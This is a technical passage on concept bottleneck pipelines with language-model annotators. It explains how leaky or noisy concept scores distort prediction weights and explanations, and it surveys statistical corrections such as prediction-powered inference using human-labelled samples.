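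4. Run the annotator with the pipeline's usual prompt, several times per text and in separate calls.
5. Report target sensitivity, signed and absolute nuisance sensitivity, and the placebo figures. Give the results separately for reviews that do not mention the service.

Suppose service scores average +0.9 for good service and −0.8 for bad, a gap of 1.7, and 200 nuisance edits each improve the food. The service score rises by one level in 40 reviews and falls by one level in six. The signed sensitivity is (40 − 6) / 200 / 1.7 = 0.10, and the absolute sensitivity is 46 / 200 / 1.7 = 0.14. If placebo edits raise eight scores and lower eight, their signed sensitivity is 0 and their absolute sensitivity is 0.05. The food therefore does bias the annotator's service scores, but much less than it biased the probes' scores.

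If 35 of the 40 increases occur in reviews that do not mention the service, the annotator is inferring information missing from the text, so the first fix is a firmer instruction in the response guide to answer "not applicable". The developer can then rerun the same edits to see whether the new instruction worked, and use the target edits to check that the annotator's scores still change when the service described in the review changes.

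## Effects of wrong concept scores on predictions, explanations and corrections

If editing the text about food changes an annotator's service scores, the error affects the prediction layer, which learns its weights from the recorded scores and then applies them to new scores. The effect depends on the direction of the mistakes. Annotators A and B from the earlier example both have a kappa of 0.70 with the true service concept, but A's mistakes all move the scores towards the task label, while B's are random.

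### What errors do to the weights

Let Y be 1 if the reviewer recommends the restaurant, and let S be 1 if the recorded score says that the review praises the service. In a linear layer with this one concept, the weight is the difference between two shares:

w = P(Y = 1 | S = 1) − P(Y = 1 | S = 0).

| Source of the scores | Recommend, if the score is 1 | Recommend, if the score is 0 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
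| The true concept | 70% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Annotator B, random errors | 64% | 36% | 0.28 |
| Annotator A, errors leaning towards the label | 85% | 15% | 0.70 |

B's errors put some reviews into the wrong group regardless of the recommendation, which makes the two groups more alike. When both answers are equally common, random errors at a rate e multiply the weight by 1 − 2e, here 0.7. A's errors move reviews with a recommendation into the group with praise and reviews without one out of it, which makes the groups differ more. A user would conclude from A's weight that service matters almost twice as much as it does.

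With several concepts, errors in one score also distort the weights of the others. Suppose food and service are each scored +1 or −1, they agree in 80% of reviews, and the star rating is exactly 3 + food. With correct scores, linear regression would give food a weight of 1 and service a weight of 0. If the annotator gets the food wrong at random in 15% of reviews and the service always right, the weights become 0.54 for food and 0.37 for service. Service gets a positive weight because its score helps to predict the food where the food score is wrong. Anyone explaining ratings from these weights would attribute them partly to service, although they depend only on food and every service score is correct.

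### Correcting every score

Now let the predictor simply output the service score as its prediction, and let a person correct every score in 1,000 reviews.

| | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores | 150 | 150 |
| Corrections that make a wrong prediction right | 0 | 105 |
| Corrections that make a right prediction wrong | 150 | 45 |
| Accuracy before correction | 85% | 64% |
| Accuracy after correction | 70% | 70% |

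After correction, both pipelines take the true concept as input, so they reach the same accuracy. B gains six percentage points because its random errors had removed useful information. A loses 15 points because its errors had carried information about the label that the true concept lacks. Intervention therefore distinguishes two annotators that kappa does not. The drop for A equals its surplus accuracy over the true concept, so intervention is another form of the surplus-accuracy test and also requires human scores.

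A developer who judged corrections only by their effect on accuracy would tell users not to correct A's scores, so the false explanations would remain.

A rise in accuracy after correction doesn't prove that the scores are free of leakage, because the gain from fixing random errors can exceed the loss from removing leakage. If a quarter of A's scores are flipped at random, accuracy before correction is 67.5%, so correcting the scores raises it by 2.5 points even though the annotator still copies the label.

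### When several concepts or a retrained layer blur the result

When the prediction is a number, accuracy captures only part of the effect of wrong concept scores. Suppose the layer predicts the probability of a recommendation, using the weights in the first table. The figures below are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| | Scores as recorded | Corrected scores, old weights | Corrected scores, refitted weights |
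|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 0.128 | 0.233 | 0.210 |
| Annotator B | 0.230 | 0.214 | 0.210 |

For A, about 0.02 of the increase in error comes from the exaggerated weight, and refitting removes that part. The other 0.08 comes from losing the leaked information. To separate the two, a developer has to measure the error before and after refitting.

With several concepts, refitting can hide a leak. If the food and service scores reflect the same overall impression, a refitted layer can recover from the food score the information it lost when someone corrected the service score, so accuracy hardly drops. Correcting all the concepts at once avoids this. The test can also be uninformative when one concept dominates. In the sports-news bottleneck, predictions depended almost entirely on one concept that nearly paraphrased the label, so correcting the other scores would change few predictions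 whether they leak or not.

A model can also be trained to respond well to corrections without having faithful concept scores. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary image network with no concept layer, chose 22 of its neurons, and set them to the true concept values during part of the training. The training penalised wrong predictions made with these values but never rewarded the neurons for detecting the concepts. The finished network still became more accurate as users supplied more concept values. Other leaky models trained without such a penalty barely responded to corrections when the concept list was incomplete. A model's response to corrections therefore depends on how its developers trained the prediction layer as well as on its scores. In most text pipelines, the prediction layer is a plain regression on the recorded scores, which makes the results of correction tests easier to interpret.

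### Random noise in image bottlenecks

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the effects of training a bottleneck on wrong concept labels. They flipped each yes/no label at random with a probability of 10% to 40% and trained image models on the result. The main task was to identify 200 bird species from 112 concepts.

| Concept labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy after correcting every concept |
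|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Flipping 10% of the labels lowered species accuracy by 16.6 percentage points. Concept accuracy fell less, from 96.5% to 85.4%, but with 112 concepts this raises the number of wrong scores per photograph from about 4 to about 16. A score for how well the learned representations match the true concepts fell from 84.3% to 58.4%. On a second dataset, which has animals instead of birds, flipping 30% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 9.4 points.

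The last column of the table shows the damage to the prediction layer's weights. Once someone has corrected every concept, the layer's inputs are right, so the remaining loss must come from what it learned. At 40% noise, the model with all 112 concepts corrected was still less accurate than the clean model with none corrected. Park and colleagues found that the weights for one sparrow species kept roughly their original order at 20% noise, but at 40%, informative concepts such as a grey back had lost most of their weight to irrelevant ones. Wrong corrections from users also harmed the noisy models more.

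About 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than average, and these accounted for most of the damage. At 40% noise, the models scored them correctly only 39.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights all belonged to this group. Park and colleagues suspect that ambiguous and rare concepts suffer most. If a feature appears in 5% of photographs, flipping 20% of its labels leaves only about one in six positive labels correct.

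The paper proposes two remedies. The first is sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that searches for network parameters at which small changes barely increase the error. It raised species accuracy at 20% noise from 50.4% to 54.2%. The second is to have users correct the concepts the model is least certain about. With both remedies and ten corrections per photograph, accuracy at 20% noise reached 85.1%, compared with 62.1% for the ordinary model with ten random corrections. At 40% noise, the same combination of remedies reached only 12.4%.

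Park and colleagues expect their main findings to apply to bottlenecks that use language models, and they call for a study of the noise in labels from these models. But they injected the kind of error that annotator B makes. An annotator whose scores lean towards the class label would raise accuracy instead of lowering it. Correcting the least certain scores would not help much if the annotator confidently infers good service from a customer's overall satisfaction. The researchers also tested flipping concepts only in images whose class label they had changed, but this doesn't push the scores towards the label. The results apply most directly to systems such as C³M, in which a small network learns concepts from another model's labels.

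### Training with labels that are known to be noisy

C³M was an early attempt to keep ChatGPT's mistakes from spreading to the smaller network. Tan and colleagues blended pairs of training texts, many of which combined human and ChatGPT labels. For texts i and j, the network's internal representations, the concept labels and the task labels are all averaged with the same λ, which is at least 0.5. For the concept labels this gives

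ĉ = λcᵢ + (1 − λ)cⱼ.

As a simplified example, blending a four-star review that praises the service (+1) with a two-star review that criticises it (−1) at λ = 0.7 gives a service label of 0.4 and a rating of 3.4. The network is never trained to match one doubtful label exactly, so a single mistake influences it less.

On restaurant reviews, the best network predicted the star rating correctly 69.9% of the time when Tan and colleagues added ChatGPT's labels without blending, and 72.9% with blending. Blending also raised its agreement with the concept labels, most of them ChatGPT's, by about five points. Accuracy rose more on film reviews, but most of that gain probably came from the additional training reviews. With only 100 training reviews, all labelled by people, accuracy was 82.3%, and with 1,000 more reviews, ChatGPT's labels and blending, it was 99.7%. An ordinary network without concepts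 improved almost as much, from 84.1% to 99.1%.

The system's response to corrections is weak evidence that its scores are faithful. Accuracy improved as the researchers replaced more predicted concepts with the reference labels, but many of those labels came from ChatGPT. In one example, a customer gave a bakery four stars and warned of a long queue. The network missed the concepts "Waiting time" and "Waiting area" and predicted five stars. The prediction changed to four when ChatGPT's labels were entered, which were negative for the time and positive for the area. A person then changed the area to "unknown", because ChatGPT had mislabelled it, and the prediction stayed at four. Since the rating was correct with either label for the area, it could not be used to tell which label was faithful.

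A more recent method for images offers a formal guarantee. In the system that Li and Huai (2026) describe in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, GPT-3 lists typical features of each class, and an object detector looks for them in each picture and reports its confidence. The program keeps a concept if the confidence is at least 1 − λ. To choose λ, it computes a loss between 0 and 1 on N calibration images and takes the smallest λ for which the average loss is at most

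α − (1 − α) / N.

The expected loss on a new image is then at most α for any distribution of images, provided the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that their order carries no information. The program does this for three losses and keeps the largest λ. The losses measure whether the chosen concepts fit the image better than other classes' concepts do, whether they cover the class's list, and whether they differ from each other.

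None of these losses compares a label with what a person sees in the image. The guarantee therefore doesn't limit how many labels are wrong, although the paper presents the method as a defence against hallucinated concepts. The detector also searches each training image only for concepts from the image's true class, which puts information about the class into the labels, much as CB-LLM's correction does. The system identified 75.5% of the birds, compared with 74.4% for the better of two rivals. On the hardest species it reached 25.0%, compared with 20.0%, but only after the researchers pasted rare features into extra training images.

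The same calibration could provide evidence about faithfulness if people scored the calibration data. For example, the loss could be the share of the concepts people find in a text that the program leaves out. A guarantee on that loss would limit missed concepts, but not concepts the program wrongly reports.

Human labels improved the concepts themselves in experiments by Debole and colleagues, whose method spreads a few expert labels to similar images. The table compares the best result from three systems based on vision-language models with the result from 340 expert-labelled images. All figures are F1 scores from 0 to 1, averaged over classes.

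| Images | Concepts, model labels only | Concepts, with 340 labelled images | Task, model labels only | Task, with 340 labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured 3D shapes | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Skin lesions | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Birds | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

On the shapes and faces, the systems without human labels predicted the task almost perfectly from poor concept scores, so a developer who looked only at the task results would have seen little reason to pay for expert labels. The method's confidence in its concept scores matched its actual accuracy much more closely than the other systems' confidence matched theirs. The method needs a model whose embeddings place similar inputs close together, and nobody has yet shown that text embeddings do this well enough for concepts such as irony.

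### Correcting an estimated weight with a random sample

Some studies estimate how strongly a concept is associated with an outcome across a collection of texts, where individual scores don't matter. Statistical methods exist for this that work even if the model's labels are badly biased.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, showed why such methods are necessary. In a simulation with labels that were 90% accurate, 95% confidence intervals for a regression coefficient contained the true value only 40% of the time. Their remedy, design-based supervised learning, has experts label a random sample in which every text has a known probability π of selection. It then replaces each machine label with

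Ỹ = ĝ + (R / π)(Y − ĝ),

where ĝ is the label predicted from the machine's output and other information, Y is the expert's label, and R is 1 for texts in the sample and 0 for the rest. If experts check one text in 20 and reject a label predicted with a value of 0.9, the corrected value is 0.9 − 20 × 0.9 = −17.1. That number is meaningless for the text itself, but it stands in for similar mistakes among the texts that nobody checked, so averages and regression coefficients come out right. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) follows the same idea. It estimates the coefficients from machine labels, measures on the expert-labelled texts how far the machine's errors shift them, and subtracts the shift.

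Both methods originally treated the machine labels as the outcome of the regression, whereas a bottleneck uses them as inputs. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, cover this case with an estimator that only requires running the same regression three times:

corrected weight = (weight from machine scores on the large sample) + (weight from human scores on the small sample − weight from machine scores on the small sample).

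Suppose annotator A scores 10,000 reviews and people score a random 500 of them. A regression on A's scores for the other 9,500 gives a weight of 0.70. On the 500 reviews, the regression gives 0.42 with human scores and 0.73 with A's scores. The corrected weight is 0.70 + (0.42 − 0.73) = 0.39, close to the true 0.40. The estimate from the 500 human scores alone would also be right on average, but its standard error would be 0.041 instead of 0.033. About 780 human scores would be needed to match the corrected estimate's standard error.

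Kluger and colleagues found that uncorrected estimates from real data were sometimes off by a third or more. In one test, they regressed house prices on satellite-based predictions of night-time light and road density instead of measurements, which consistently overestimated the coefficient for light. Using only the 1,500 accurate measurements avoided the bias, but the estimates varied so much that some were further from the truth than the biased ones. The estimator that combined measurements and predictions was approximately unbiased and varied less.

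Design-based supervised learning helps most when human labels are scarce. *LUCID* (2026) applied it to labelled steps of mathematical reasoning. With 200 expert labels, the typical error of the coefficients was less than a seventh of the error from expert labels alone. The two approaches were equal at about 1,200 labels, and expert labels alone did slightly better between roughly 2,900 and 17,000. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) also found datasets on which the method fell behind once nearly all the expert labels were in use, but could not identify how those datasets differed from the others.

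### Conditions on the human sample

The sample has to be random. A developer can use reviews picked for looking difficult only if each review's probability of selection is known. The sample also has to be separate from the data used to develop the annotator. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that reusing training data makes the prediction errors look too small and the confidence intervals too narrow. A developer who revised the annotation prompt until the annotator's scores matched 500 human scores therefore needs new human scores for the correction.

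The methods also treat the human labels as the truth. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, relax this assumption by correcting twice. Two people label each sampled text, and an expert decides the label for a random subset, which is more likely to include texts where the two disagree. The expert's decisions correct the human labels, which then correct the machine's. This reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's decisions alone. The result can be no more valid than the expert's judgement, so any bias the expert shares with the annotator model remains.

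Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, combine at least three imperfect annotators instead of using human labels. They assume that the annotators' errors are independent given the true label and observable features of the text. These features can include embeddings, which may capture the overall mood of a review and so allow for some shared bias. With more than three annotators, a developer can detect some violations of the assumption from the data. But language models often make the same mistakes, so a developer who suspects that they share a bias towards the label has good reason to pay for human scores.

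### Which claims about the weights a sample can repair

A random sample of human labels can correct claims about the reviews as a whole. The claim that reviewers who praise the service recommend the restaurant 70 percentage points more often is false, and the correction lowers the figure to about 40. The same approach works for estimating the share of reviews that praise the service or for comparing cities. The corrected figure is still an association, so it doesn't show that better service would lead to more recommendations.

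The corrected weight of 0.40 doesn't describe the running system, which uses 0.70. Putting 0.40 into the prediction layer while annotator A still supplies the scores would raise the mean squared error from 0.128 to 0.150. To use the corrected weight, the developer would also need faithful scores for new reviews. Ludwig and colleagues similarly distinguish predicting an outcome from text, which requires that the model has not trained on the researcher's sample, from measuring a concept for later analysis, for which the model's outputs alone are not enough. A bottleneck does both, so accurate predictions don't establish that its weights mean what they appear to mean.

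The correction also cannot fix a badly chosen concept. "Overall Restaurant Quality" would keep a large weight after any correction, because it restates the rating. Longer concept lists also require more human scoring. Scoring 500 reviews on 30 concepts takes 15,000 human judgements, and the standard error of the weight from human scores alone would still be about 0.10 for a concept that appears in 5% of reviews.

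The human sample also can't be used to check most explanations of individual predictions. If a restaurant owner reads that a review counted as a recommendation because it praised the service, that explanation depends on one score for one text. The sample can show that 15% of such scores are wrong, but not whether this one is, unless the review is in the sample.
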